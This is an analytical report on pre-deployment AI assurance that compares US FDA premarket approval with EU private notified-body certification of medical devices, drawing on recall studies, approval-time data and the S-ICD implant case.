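# Government Licensing or Accredited Private Auditors for Pre-Deployment AI Assurance: The Evidence from Medical Device Approval

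## How the US and the EU approve medical devices, and why AI policy compares them

Pre-deployment assurance means that someone other than the developer checks that a product or an AI system meets a safety standard before it is released. A government can arrange such checks on risky AI in two main ways. Under government licensing, a public agency reviews the evidence and must give its approval before the developer may release. Under accredited private auditing, the government authorises and supervises private organisations that assess developers or products, usually for a fee that the developer pays. The usual worries are that private auditors will be lenient with the clients who pay them and that agencies will be slow and short of expertise.

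Medical devices offer the closest long-running comparison between government licensing and accredited private auditing. In the United States, a federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether the riskiest devices may go on sale. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies have certified such devices since the 1990s. Many manufacturers sell the same model in both markets, so researchers can compare how the two systems handle the same heart valve or artificial hip.

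The comparison concerns two categories of AI. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. High-risk AI systems are systems for uses that the EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, lists as risky, such as hiring, credit or medical devices. *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, gives 2 August 2028 as the compliance date for high-risk systems built into products, including most AI-enabled medical devices.

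### Risk classes and routes to market

The US and the EU both sort devices by risk and require more of riskier ones. The US has three classes. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012), a systematic review of studies of both systems, gives stethoscopes as an example of class I, CT scanners of class II, and pacemakers and replacement heart valves of class III. About two-thirds of newly marketed devices, including most of class I, need no formal FDA evaluation.

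Most class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning that it raises no new concerns about safety or effectiveness. The maker seldom has to run a clinical trial. Class III devices are supposed to go through premarket approval (PMA), which is much harder. In its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* guidance, the FDA reserves this route for devices that sustain life, are substantially important for preventing impairment of health, or carry a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The maker must supply enough valid scientific evidence to assure the agency that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. In *PMA Approvals*, the FDA calls an approval "in effect, a private license" to market the device.

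Most submissions take the easier route. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA received 4,151 submissions for 510(k) clearance, against 581 PMA applications and major supplements to earlier approvals, according to the agency's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. A device's class has not always determined its route. Between 2003 and 2007 manufacturers sent 342 submissions for class III devices through the 510(k) route, and the FDA cleared 228 of them, according to a US Government Accountability Office report included in a review by Kramer and colleagues. "FDA-approved" can therefore describe a device backed by a full trial or one with hardly any new clinical evidence, so a fair comparison with Europe has to specify the route.

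The EU uses four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The European Commission (2012) listed tracheal tubes in class IIa, X-ray machines and bone plates in class IIb, and heart valves, hip replacements and breast implants in class III. Makers show that a device meets the legal requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. Makers of class I devices generally carry it out alone. For the higher classes, a notified body must take part, and it issues a certificate if it is satisfied. The maker may then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

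No European agency is responsible for that decision as the FDA is in the US. Each member state designates the notified bodies on its territory and monitors them through a national authority. In 2012 the Commission counted about 80 such bodies.

### One implant in both systems

The US and EU procedures can treat the same product very differently, as they did with a heart implant called the S-ICD. It is a defibrillator, which detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock to stop it. Its wire lies just under the skin, whereas earlier models needed one threaded through a vein into the heart. Cameron Health, a Californian company that Boston Scientific bought in 2012, developed the device.

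The device went on sale in Europe in July 2009. Kramer, Tan and colleagues (2013) report in *Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices* that the published evidence at that point was a study of 55 patients, which showed that the device worked as intended. They could not establish which notified body had assessed the device, what data that body had relied on, or whether it had asked for any follow-up. After sales began, the maker had to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened, which passed the reports to a central database that the public could not search. Doctors in the Netherlands and Germany later published their own experience with 187 patients, but no regulator had organised that work.

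The American application reached the FDA on 23 December 2011. A PMA file has a laboratory part, which covers subjects such as toxicology, wear and shelf life, and a clinical part, which includes the trial protocol, complications, device failures and data on each patient. The clinical part for the S-ICD rested on a trial that enrolled 330 people, of whom 321 underwent the implant procedure. The trial had no comparison group and instead measured the device against performance goals set in advance. The FDA published the results in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2012).

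The safety goal was that more than 79% of patients should be free of complications caused by the device itself after 180 days. The observed figure was 99%, with a lower confidence bound of 97.9%. To test effectiveness, doctors set off a dangerous heart rhythm at the time of the implant and checked that the device stopped it. It did so in all 304 patients with usable results, against a goal of 88%. Another 11 patients had at least one failed shock and never completed the test; if they count as failures, the rate falls to 96.5%. The device also delivered unnecessary shocks to 41 patients, about 13%.

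In April 2012, a panel of outside advisers voted 8–0 that there was reasonable assurance of the device's safety, 7–1 that there was reasonable assurance of its effectiveness, and 7–1 that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA approved it with conditions on 28 September 2012. Implanting doctors had to take training, and the label had to recommend the programming that had produced fewer unnecessary shocks in the trial. The FDA (2012) announced that day that the company also had to follow 1,616 patients for five years. Oversight continued after approval, and the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database lists about 200 later supplements to the original approval.

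American patients waited more than three years longer than Europeans. By the time of the US approval, doctors around the world had implanted more than 1,400 of the devices, according to Boston Scientific (2012). The FDA's review took only nine months. Most of the gap came before the application arrived, and probably reflects the larger trial more than slow officials. The extra evidence gave doctors a public record of how often the device misfired and how to program it to misfire less. It did not expose a bad product, since the device passed in both places and the FDA noted that no country had withdrawn it.

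Device makers pay for review in both systems. *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists the FDA's fees for the year from October 2026 as $636,732 for a PMA application and $28,653 for a 510(k) submission, with reductions of about three-quarters for small businesses. Holders of a class III approval also pay $22,286 a year for periodic reporting. Taxpayers also cover part of the cost of FDA review. In Europe the maker pays the notified body, which relies on such fees for its income.

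### What the Medical Device Regulation changed

The S-ICD entered Europe under the old directives, which scandals later discredited. *MAPPING current decision-making pathways and reimbursement processes for high-risk medical devices* (Alshaikh, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) cites the scandals over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse and over complications of transvaginal mesh. The EU responded with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021.

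Much of the reform concerns the supervision of notified bodies. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), member states still designate these bodies, but with controls at EU level, and national authorities must re-examine samples of their assessments. Notified bodies gained the right and the duty to inspect factories unannounced. They must usually send their clinical assessments of class III implants, and of some class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines, to an independent expert panel.

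The Regulation also raised the standard of proof. Makers of class III devices and implants must generally supply data from clinical investigations of their own device, and must publish a summary of its safety and clinical performance. The public is meant to have access to certificates through Eudamed, the EU's device database, but that function was not yet working in early 2025.

Some of the change only made existing powers explicit. The MDR allows a notified body to attach conditions to a certificate, such as a follow-up study. Kramer and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the earlier directives gave nobody the authority to require such studies. Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification*, read the directives differently and found a few cases. One notified body had demanded follow-up studies for three novel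 implants, and one of those studies led it to cancel the certificate. Under either reading, the practice was rare. Of the 40 bodies surveyed, 13 answered, and the 11 that could give totals had issued about 2,600 certificates for high-risk devices between 2012 and 2021. Only about 1% of these certificates carried any restriction.

The MDR left approval decisions with private notified bodies. The EU has repeatedly extended the transition to the MDR, and class III devices and class IIb implants certified under the earlier directives have until the end of 2027 to comply. Most research comparing outcomes in Europe and America therefore describes the directives. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would keep notified bodies and add joint teams of national and European experts to their supervision. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and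 in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) records broad support among governments, along with doubts about the cost of the teams and about fee cuts for small manufacturers, which could weaken the notified bodies' finances. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

### Four functions that any assurance system must assign

"Public" and "private" are rough labels, because each of these arrangements mixes the two. Any assurance system must specify who writes the standard, who gathers the evidence, who decides, and who chooses and pays the assessor.

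| Function | US, premarket approval | EU, old directives | EU, MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | Congress and the FDA | EU legislators; private bodies write optional technical standards | As before, and the Commission can add common specifications |
| Gathers the evidence | The maker | The maker | The maker, normally with a clinical investigation for class III and implants |
| Decides | The FDA, often with advice from an outside panel | A notified body | A notified body, with expert-panel scrutiny for some high-risk devices |
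| Chooses and pays the assessor | No choice of assessor; the maker pays a fee and taxpayers pay part | The maker chooses and pays | The maker chooses and pays |

The two systems have more in common than their labels suggest. Both rely on evidence that the maker produces, and in both the maker pays the assessor. They differ in who makes the decision and in whether the maker can choose its assessor. A company that dislikes the FDA's questions has no other American agency to try, whereas a company in Europe can choose among notified bodies before it applies.

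That choice could matter, because many separate notified bodies made Europe's approval decisions and their reported refusal rates differed. In the survey by Dobrzynska and colleagues, one body reported 563 certificates and no refusals, while another reported about 1,000 certificates and 200 refusals. The bodies may have had different applicants, so the figures do not prove that some were lenient.

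The US also uses private reviewers for some 510(k) submissions. The FDA accredits these reviewers and waives its fee when one of them submits the file.

### Why a gap in outcomes need not come from private review

If devices approved in Europe failed more often, the private assessors would not necessarily be the cause, because the US and European systems also differed in what the manufacturer had to show and in how much of the decision outsiders could read.

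Under the directives, a maker had to demonstrate safety and performance, meaning that the device does what its maker intends. The American test is effectiveness, which means that patients benefit. A stent that holds an artery open performs, but it is effective only if the people who receive it do better. The European Union's *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993), which covered most devices other than powered implants, required only that any risks be "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient".

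Seven FDA rejections show how this complicates the comparison. Ralph Jugo, a device consultant whose work Kramer and colleagues review, looked at seven devices that the FDA turned down between 2002 and 2007, five of which had been approved in Europe. The FDA's reasons included missing clinical data and results that fell short of statistical significance on important measures. A notified body that applied European law faithfully might have had no ground to refuse on those points, so the five approvals do not by themselves show that notified bodies were lax. A public agency bound by the same directive could have approved the same devices.

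The American standard was looser in practice than on paper. The same review describes an analysis of 123 studies behind PMA approvals of heart and blood-vessel devices from 2000 to 2007. Only 27% of the studies were randomised, and 88% of the main outcomes were indirect measures of benefit, such as whether a lead had been implanted successfully. The S-ICD's test of effectiveness, a shock on the operating table, was also an indirect measure. The difference in standards was real but smaller than the words "performance" and "effectiveness" imply. Nobody can say how much smaller, because researchers could not run the same analysis on European files.

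The FDA posts a summary of the evidence for each PMA device and keeps searchable databases of recalls and reported harms. Europe published very little under the directives. The 2012 review reports that when researchers asked manufacturers for pre-market data on devices that had been withdrawn or recalled in Britain, only 2% supplied it. This secrecy can make a system look safer than it is, because fewer failures come to light, while a lower standard of proof can make the private assessors look worse than they are. These two errors may not cancel out.

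The MDR raised the standard, made more of the record public and tightened supervision all at once, but left the decision with private assessors. If European devices become safer under it, that would suggest that private assessors can do better with stricter rules and closer oversight, but it would not show how a public agency would have done under the same rules.

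## Recall studies that compare devices approved in Europe and in the United States

Most studies that compare the safety of the two systems count recalls and safety alerts, because regulators publish these more readily than data on patient outcomes. The strongest evidence against the European system comes from Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. They followed 309 new devices that received CE marks between 2005 and 2010, under the old directives. Devices approved first in the EU later had more safety alerts and recalls than those approved first in the US.

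### How the 2016 study counted alerts and recalls

Hwang's team searched public and commercial databases for press releases and other announcements of approvals, and found 245 cardiovascular, 36 orthopaedic and 28 neurological devices. The team then searched FDA and European regulators' databases for US approvals, and for alerts and recalls up to January 2016. TechNewsLit (2016), a science and business news site, reports that the alerts and recalls came from American, British and German records and included software upgrades that corrected faults. A software fix could therefore count as much as the recall of a heart-assist system that stopped without warning.

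Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (26.7%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14.3%) approved first in the US. The crude risk ratio, EU-first to US-first, is 1.87, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.0 to 3.4. *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*, a trade-press report from NeuroNews, gives the same interval but a ratio of 2.1, which does not match the counts.

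Hwang's team then adjusted for differences between the groups with a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard at a given time is the rate at which devices with no alert so far receive their first one. The model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard common to all devices, each x is a characteristic of the device, and each b measures the effect of that characteristic. If x₁ equals 1 for devices approved first in the EU and 0 for the others, exp(b₁) is the hazard ratio between them. The team controlled for time, medical field, regulatory pathway and the size of the company, and added a separate marker for devices approved only in the EU.

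The adjusted hazard ratio was 2.9 (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2). At any given time, among similar devices that had not yet received an alert, those approved first in the EU were about 2.9 times as likely to receive one in the next short period as those approved first in the US. This is a ratio of rates, so it does not mean that 2.9 times as many devices eventually had problems. For recalls alone, NeuroNews reports a ratio of 4.6.

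The direction of the result is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. The interval is wide largely because only 11 devices in the American group had a problem. Four more such devices would have cut the crude ratio from 1.9 to 1.4.

### Devices that never reached the American market

Both systems had approved 206 of the 309 devices, 129 of them first in the EU and 77 first in the US. The other 103 had a CE mark but no US approval. Hwang's team counted these 103 as "approved first in the EU", which brought that group to 232. *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, an article on the cardiology news site TCTMD, describes all 232 as not yet approved in the US, although 129 of them were.

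An alert in Europe means different things depending on why the device lacks US approval. If the FDA rejected the device, the alert suggests that the agency protected Americans. If the company never applied, perhaps because it saw too small a market, the alert is not evidence about the FDA's judgement. A company might also have dropped its American plans because the device was failing in Europe, in which case the failure explains the missing approval. The count of 62 combines all of these cases with devices that the FDA later accepted.

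European approval without American approval was common at the time. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, looked at 27 newly CE-marked devices that Austrian assessors had reviewed before deciding on reimbursement. Only seven also had FDA approval.

Ralph Jugo, a consultant, identified five devices that the FDA rejected but that were on sale in Europe, and found no safety problems with them in reports from France, Germany or the United Kingdom. Kramer and colleagues call this an extremely limited sample. European reporting was also patchy, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that the devices were safe. Hwang's study probably undercounted problems among its 103 devices too, because a device never sold in America would not normally appear in the FDA's recall database.

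The separate marker for EU-only devices should remove much of this difficulty from the adjusted figure. With that marker, the hazard ratio for EU-first approval compares the 129 EU-first devices that later won US approval with the 77 that the US approved first. If Hwang's team set up the model this way, the ratio of 2.9 describes devices that passed both systems. Lenient notified bodies then cannot fully explain it, because the FDA eventually approved the same products.

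The order of approval may then mostly reflect how early in development a device reached patients. Hwang and colleagues similarly conclude that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm. By the time a device reached the FDA, its maker had often had years to run a larger trial and correct faults. The result therefore supports testing before sale more strongly than it supports public reviewers over private ones.

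The US devices in the comparison were also approved through different routes. TCTMD reports that only 21% of them had gone through a new PMA application. Another 37% were supplements to an earlier PMA, 40% used the 510(k) route, and 2% came in under an exemption for devices that treat rare conditions. Many of the US decisions therefore rested on much less than a full PMA review.

The way Hwang's team chose the sample may also have favoured the US. Every device had to have a CE mark from 2005 to 2010. The study would therefore have missed any device that the FDA approved first and that failed before its maker took it to Europe, but it would have included devices that failed in Europe before reaching the US. The number of missed American failures is unknown, but the American group had only 11 problems, so a handful more would affect the comparison.

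### An industry-funded count that found no difference

Before 2016 there was hardly any comparative evidence. Kramer and colleagues screened 6,485 search results, consulted experts and checked reference lists, and found 20 studies of the European and US systems. Nineteen of them covered the FDA. Only one directly compared recalls in Europe and the US, and the reviewers concluded that it was still unclear which approach gave patients better outcomes.

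The Boston Consulting Group compared European and American recalls in a study funded by AdvaMed, the American device makers' trade association. In *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment*, Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall (2011) estimated that Europe had 21 high-risk recalls a year between 2005 and 2009. The American figure, which they took from work by Ralph Hall of the University of Minnesota, was 21.2. They concluded that earlier approval in Europe did not seem to make devices less safe.

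The FDA calls its most serious recalls class I, although class I devices are the least risky. A class I recall means a reasonable chance of serious injury or death. Europe had no such grading and no central public list of recalls, so the consultants had to build both. They began with about 5,000 safety notices on national regulators' websites and picked out 849 that they considered matches for serious reports in the EU's records. After removing laboratory tests and radiology products, two reviewers graded the remaining 633 notices by the FDA's definitions and identified 63 high-risk recalls. The EU's records held 1,412 serious reports in all, so the consultants multiplied 63 by 1,412/849, or 1.66, to estimate 105 high-risk recalls over five years.

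The multiplication assumes that the unexamined reports contained the same share of high-risk recalls as the examined ones. The grading was also unreliable. When the consultants checked the FDA's database, they found that 27 of the 102 notices they had first graded as severe belonged in a lower class. They could correct such errors only where the FDA had recorded a recall of the same device.

Nobody knew how many devices Europe had approved, so even an exact count of recalls would not have produced a recall rate. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare rates, but suggest that Europe's may have been lower because Europe probably approved more devices. That is possible, but the denominator should also account for how many patients received each device and how long they had it.

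Soon after the report appeared, Wolfe and Carome, two physicians at the consumer group Public Citizen, made several of these points in *Report critical of U.S. medical device approval process is flawed*. They objected to the industry funding and to the assumption that European regulators used the same threshold for alerts as the FDA used for recalls. They also complained that the consultants had given no criteria for grading severity. This criticism is unfair, because the report lists examples for each grade.

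The consultants found 23 high-risk recalls that appeared in both systems; 12 were posted first in the US and 11 first in Europe. Wolfe and Carome's best argument was that if recalls came at about the same time but approval came earlier in Europe, European patients had been exposed to the faulty device for longer. Those patients could therefore have suffered more harm even if both systems had the same number of recalls.

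### What British records revealed

In *Medical-device recalls in the UK and the device-regulation process*, Heneghan, Thompson and colleagues used the British regulator's public warnings from 2006 to 2010 to identify 197 withdrawn or recalled devices. They wrote to the makers of 192 of them to ask which body had approved the device, what clinical data that body had used and what had gone wrong. Only four makers supplied the information.

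The notified bodies were no more willing to share the data. Thompson and Heneghan report that these bodies treated it as confidential. The 2025 *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reproduces an e-mail that describes a notified body as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer" that considers clinical data commercially sensitive. Researchers could see that a device had failed but could not judge whether the assessor should have known.

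The British figures also show that counts of safety problems depend heavily on which notices are included. Manufacturers' safety notices rose about twelvefold, from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. British devices are very unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so most of the rise probably came from changes in reporting. Differences in reporting could also badly distort a comparison between countries based on manufacturers' notices.

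### Recall rates by pathway in the United States

American recall data are much fuller than European data, and they allow a comparison between two levels of review run by the same agency. The FDA requires more evidence for PMA than for 510(k) clearance, so if stricter review led directly to fewer recalls, PMA devices should have a lower recall rate.

Early studies seemed to show this. Zuckerman and colleagues (2011), whose work Kramer and colleagues review, found that 80 of 113 high-risk recalls (71%) from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). Hall put the share at 81% of 118 recalls. OrthoBuzz's *BMJ recently published two studies of interest to orthopaedists* (2016) reports Hwang's results alongside another American finding, that 510(k) devices were 11.5 times as likely to be recalled as PMA devices.

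The shares mean little by themselves, because the FDA clears far more devices through 510(k) than it approves through PMA. Hall calculated that 99.6% of 19,873 submissions had led to no high-risk recall. In a report that AdvaMed also funded, the Battelle Memorial Institute found high-risk recalls for 0.16% of 510(k) devices and 0.85% of PMA devices. PMA devices therefore had the higher recall rate, even though 510(k) devices made up the larger share of recalls.

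The most thorough study, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), confirms the reversal. It followed every device that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 until the end of 2019. It counted each device's first recall and used a Cox model to account for the different lengths of time that devices had been on sale.

| Outcome | 510(k) (28,246 devices) | PMA (310 devices) | Hazard ratio, PMA against 510(k) |
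|---|---|---|---|
| Any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% | 2.7 (95% interval 2.2 to 3.4) |
| High-risk recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% | 7.3 (95% interval 4.4 to 12.1) |

Devices cleared through 510(k) still accounted for 97% of all recalls, because they made up 99% of the devices. Dubin and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies counted PMA supplements as separate devices. One of those studies counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years, while Dubin's team counted 310 over ten. Including supplements would inflate the denominator and make the PMA recall rate look very small.

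PMA devices are riskier to begin with, so a fault in one is more likely to injure someone. The records also attribute faults introduced by later supplements to the original approval. Some PMA devices have dozens of supplements, many of them approved on little or no clinical data. For these reasons, the records are not evidence that PMA review makes devices more dangerous.

The FDA also monitors PMA devices more closely after sale than 510(k) devices. *Before and After Market Testing Rare for Cardiovascular Devices* describes a study of heart devices that had high-risk recalls. The FDA had required follow-up studies for 22 of the PMA devices, just under half, and for none of the 510(k) devices. RAPS's *study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* summarises a later study of 193 PMA devices approved from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them had had a serious recall,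 including 40.0% of the devices for which the FDA had required a follow-up study and 22.6% of the others.

The follow-up studies may have uncovered faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or the FDA may have ordered them for the devices that worried it most. Recall data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A higher recall rate in Europe or the United States can therefore result from riskier products or better monitoring as well as from weaker review. Hwang's controls for pathway and medical field partly account for differences in risk, but they cannot correct for unreported faults.

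### Recalls as a measure of harm

A recall happens only after someone notices a fault, reports it, and persuades the maker or the regulator to act. Kramer and colleagues give the example of a defibrillator wire that broke too often. The FDA received 679 reports about it before the recall but did not identify the problem, partly because the reports varied in quality and were lost among many others. Faults in widely used devices are more likely to be detected than faults in rare ones, because more doctors see the devices fail.

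Differences in how faults were detected probably biased Hwang's comparison in both directions. Europe's scattered reporting would have hidden some faults in devices sold only there. Devices sold on both sides of the Atlantic were watched by two sets of regulators, so their faults had more chances to be found. The European Commission's *Exploiting globally available safety information on medical devices* (2017) found that no regulator, in the EU or elsewhere, had systematically used all the alerts and recalls published worldwide.

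Counting each recalled model equally also hides large differences in the size and consequences of recalls, and it omits informal withdrawals. One American study in Kramer's review found that 70 serious recalls had affected over 28 million products, about 12 million of them insulin pumps or blood glucose meters. Dubin and colleagues note that the recall of a metal hip implant, which the FDA graded as moderate, did far more damage to public health than the high-risk recall of a surgical stapler cleared in the same year. They add that manufacturers sometimes withdraw a troubled device without a formal recall.

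Many recalls also have little to do with approval. Davis and colleagues judged that 46% of high-risk recalls in Europe arose from problems, such as poor design, that a reviewer might have caught before sale. Hall's figure for the US was 45%. The rest mostly involved manufacturing, supply or labelling. Such judgements are subjective, as Kramer's team warned about Hall's work, and the similar percentages do not show that the two systems caught faults equally well. But if the judgements are even roughly right, about half of the recalls in these studies reflect factory control more than the approval decision.

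Recall counts also don't measure benefits. Supporters of the European system argue that earlier access helps some patients. Hwang's team answers that a device's true benefit may become clear only after the trials the FDA requires. European doctors may also have made little use of the early access. Hwang, citing economic research by Matthew Grennan and colleagues, told TCTMD that devices without trial results sold poorly. If so, an alert on an EU-first device may have affected fewer patients than one would expect from the approval dates.

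### Missing trial results and the lack of evidence on the MDR

Data on patients' health would be a better test than recalls, but most devices lack such data. *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on device registries, notes that researchers produce clinical outcome data for only a small minority of devices, even among high-risk ones.

Hwang's team found the same gap among the 75 of the 309 devices that it classed as major innovations. These devices were the first of their kind, used new technology, came with new claims of safety or effectiveness, or were for new groups of patients. Makers or researchers had published the main trial for only 37 of the 75 (49%). Publication was also slow, with results in print for 7% one year after approval and 37% after five years.

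Two later reviews by CORE-MD, a European research consortium on evidence for high-risk devices, found even less published evidence from before approval. One of them, *Quality and transparency of evidence for implantable cardiovascular medical devices* (2025), examined 71 cardiovascular devices and found that only 9% of the published studies had come out before the CE mark and only 19% were randomised trials. The other, a review of implants (CORE-MD, 2024), found no studies published before the CE mark. For 27% of the devices, it found none in a peer-reviewed journal up to 20 years after approval. The notified bodies may have seen unpublished data, so these figures do not prove that they approved devices without evidence. But doctors and patients had almost no published studies to read when a device went on sale.

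Hwang's finding that devices approved first in the EU had a higher risk of alerts and recalls predates the MDR, but the 2025 *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* still cites it.

Researchers making a new comparison would have to wait for recalls to accumulate, then separate devices certified under the MDR from older ones still on sale under the transition rules. European alerts could also rise even if devices are getting safer, because the MDR obliges makers to collect safety data throughout a device's life, which should lead them to find and report more faults.

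## How long approval takes in each system

Devices that Europe approved first had more recalls, probably in part because they reached patients earlier in their development. Under the old directives, the riskiest new devices typically won European approval about three years before the FDA approved them, and device makers blamed the agency's procedures. But the gap has two parts, and only one of them concerns the assessor's speed:

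US delay = (US filing date − EU filing date) + (US review time − EU review time)

The first part is mostly the time a maker spends producing the extra evidence the FDA requires, although a company may also file late for commercial reasons. The second is the difference in how long assessors take once they have an application. This also depends somewhat on evidence, because a larger file takes longer to read.

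### The three-year gap under the old directives

Kramer and colleagues review two early studies of the gap in approval times. Gollaher and Goodall (2011) led a project by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the California Healthcare Institute, whose members include device makers. They used data from 12 companies chosen for convenience. Jugo, the consultant who studied FDA rejections, began with 42 applications that had gone to the agency's advisory panels. Of these, 23 were approved in both systems, but Jugo had to estimate some of the European dates.

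Later studies used larger samples. For *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012), sponsored by the trade associations AdvaMed and Eucomed, BCG took all 401 original PMA approvals from 2000 to 2011 and found European approval dates for 172. *Pre-marketing authorization of new medical devices in the European Union* (2015) covers 201 of 514 new devices on the FDA's lists. Hwang's team measured the gap for the 206 devices in its sample that both systems had approved.

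| Study | Devices compared | How much later the US approved them |
|---|---|---|
| Gollaher and Goodall | 46 PMA devices | About 3 years (mean) |
| Gollaher and Goodall | 510(k) devices | About 4 months (mean) |
| Jugo | 23 devices from PMA applications | 3.5 years (mean), from 34 days to 8.5 years |
| BCG | 172 PMA devices | 43 months (mean), 35 months (median) |
| *Pre-marketing authorization* | 201 new devices | 2.4 years (median) |
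| Hwang and colleagues | About 43 devices with a new PMA | 36.3 months (median) |
| Hwang and colleagues | About 82 devices with 510(k) clearance | 1 month (median) |

The estimates for high-risk devices are similar. Hwang's estimate, reported by TCTMD, deserves the most weight because the work had university funding. The trend is less certain. Gollaher and Goodall reported that the gap grew from 1.2 years in 2004 to 3.9 years in 2010, but those figures are based on five and three devices, respectively. BCG's larger sample shows a slower increase, from 38 months in 2000–2005 to 47 months in 2006–2011.

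These averages exclude devices that never won American approval. The FDA rejected five European-approved devices in Jugo's sample, on average 4.7 years after their European approval. The three-year gap also affected few products, because most devices don't need a PMA.

### How much of the gap was review

By BCG's figures, slower FDA review accounts for roughly 17 months of the 42.8-month gap between European and American approval. The FDA took an average of 20.4 months to review a PMA application, while European review took 3.4 months. The other 25.8 months, or 60% of the gap, passed between the European and American filings. BCG gives a lower share, 52%, because it counts only the 22.4 months between European approval and the American filing.

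The European review time is the least reliable number in this calculation. BCG took it from a survey in which 11 companies supplied dates for 46 devices. For an economic model in the same report, BCG assumed that European approval takes 11 months, a figure from another industry survey. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. If the European review time were 11 months, the time between filings would account for 78% of the gap.

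Jugo's data also suggest that FDA review accounted for less than half of the 3.5-year gap between European and US approval. The review averaged 16.8 months for the 31 applications with usable dates, which would be only about 40% of the gap even if European review had taken no time. For the S-ICD heart implant, about 29 of the 38 months between the two approvals had passed before the maker applied to the FDA.

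The FDA was still responsible for some of the time before filing. A maker usually needs the agency's permission to start an American trial of a high-risk device, and companies told BCG that agreeing on the trial was slow. They also said that the agency sometimes asked later for different data than it had originally requested, and that new FDA staff had to learn about a device from the beginning. The companies are interested parties, but a better-run agency could have avoided the delays they describe without lowering its standard.

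FDA review also became slower, from an average of 12.5 months in 2000 to 29.3 months in 2010 by BCG's count. The FDA reported an average of 1.2 years for 2010. Part of the difference probably comes from how the time was counted. Kramer and colleagues point out that Gollaher and Goodall counted calendar days instead of days of actual review, so their totals included time when the FDA was waiting for the company.

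The 510(k) route is a better test of the assessors' speed because the two systems' demands were more similar there. Hwang found a gap of one month. In Gollaher and Goodall's sample, the average delay had shrunk to 18 days by 2010, and of the 105 products for which the FDA wanted no new clinical data, the US cleared 65 (62%) before Europe. The companies were not a random sample and could choose where to file first. Still, private assessors had little or no visible advantage in speed when the FDA did not ask for a trial.

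### What manufacturers said about the two systems

Manufacturers also complained that the FDA was unpredictable, which average approval times don't measure. Makower and colleagues (2010) surveyed 204 device companies. Of those that answered, 85% called the European authorities predictable, while 22% called the FDA predictable. The figures for "reasonable" were 91% and 25%, and for "transparent" 85% and 27%. Companies estimated that bringing a PMA device to market cost $94 million in total, including $75 million for activities related to FDA approval.

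Kramer and colleagues write that surveys like this one support few legitimate conclusions. A device makers' association and the National Venture Capital Association helped pay for it. The respondents were about 4% of the manufacturers registered with the FDA, nobody checked the costs they reported, and the published report did not include the questions. The answers on transparency also reflect the views of the notified bodies' clients rather than those of researchers, who could not get the data.

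The complaint about unpredictability may still be fair. In a separate survey by PricewaterhouseCoopers, 63% of respondents said the FDA had changed its opinion during a review, though the survey had industry funding and only 50 respondents. A company can plan for a long review more easily than for a change in the evidence it must supply.

### European approval did not always mean access

After a device had its CE mark, many patients still had to wait for a public health system to agree to pay for it. Saptarshi Basu and John Hassenplug, two FDA employees, included this wait in their comparison. *Study: US Beats EU in Speed to Market* (Gaffney, 2012) reports that they found patients in the US got innovative high-risk devices at least as soon as patients in Germany, France, Italy and Britain. For one implantable pacemaker, the decision to pay took 14 months in the US, 37.7 months in France and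 73.4 months in Italy.

The authors had a reason to defend their employer, and times varied greatly between devices. Italy, for example, approved payment for one vascular implant in two months. But the authors' explanation is plausible, because European health systems often asked for evidence of effectiveness and value that the notified body had not required. Part of the time Europe saved at approval was therefore lost later, whereas the FDA asked for more of that evidence at the start.

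### Certification times under the MDR

The MDR kept private assessors but required them to demand more evidence, so it offers a rough test of why approval used to be fast. MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports average times from application to certificate, based on data from 138 device makers. The audit of a company's quality system took 19.5 months, and the assessment of a device's technical file took 21.8 months. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026) call these figures medians in the abstract of *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, but correctly call them averages in the main text.

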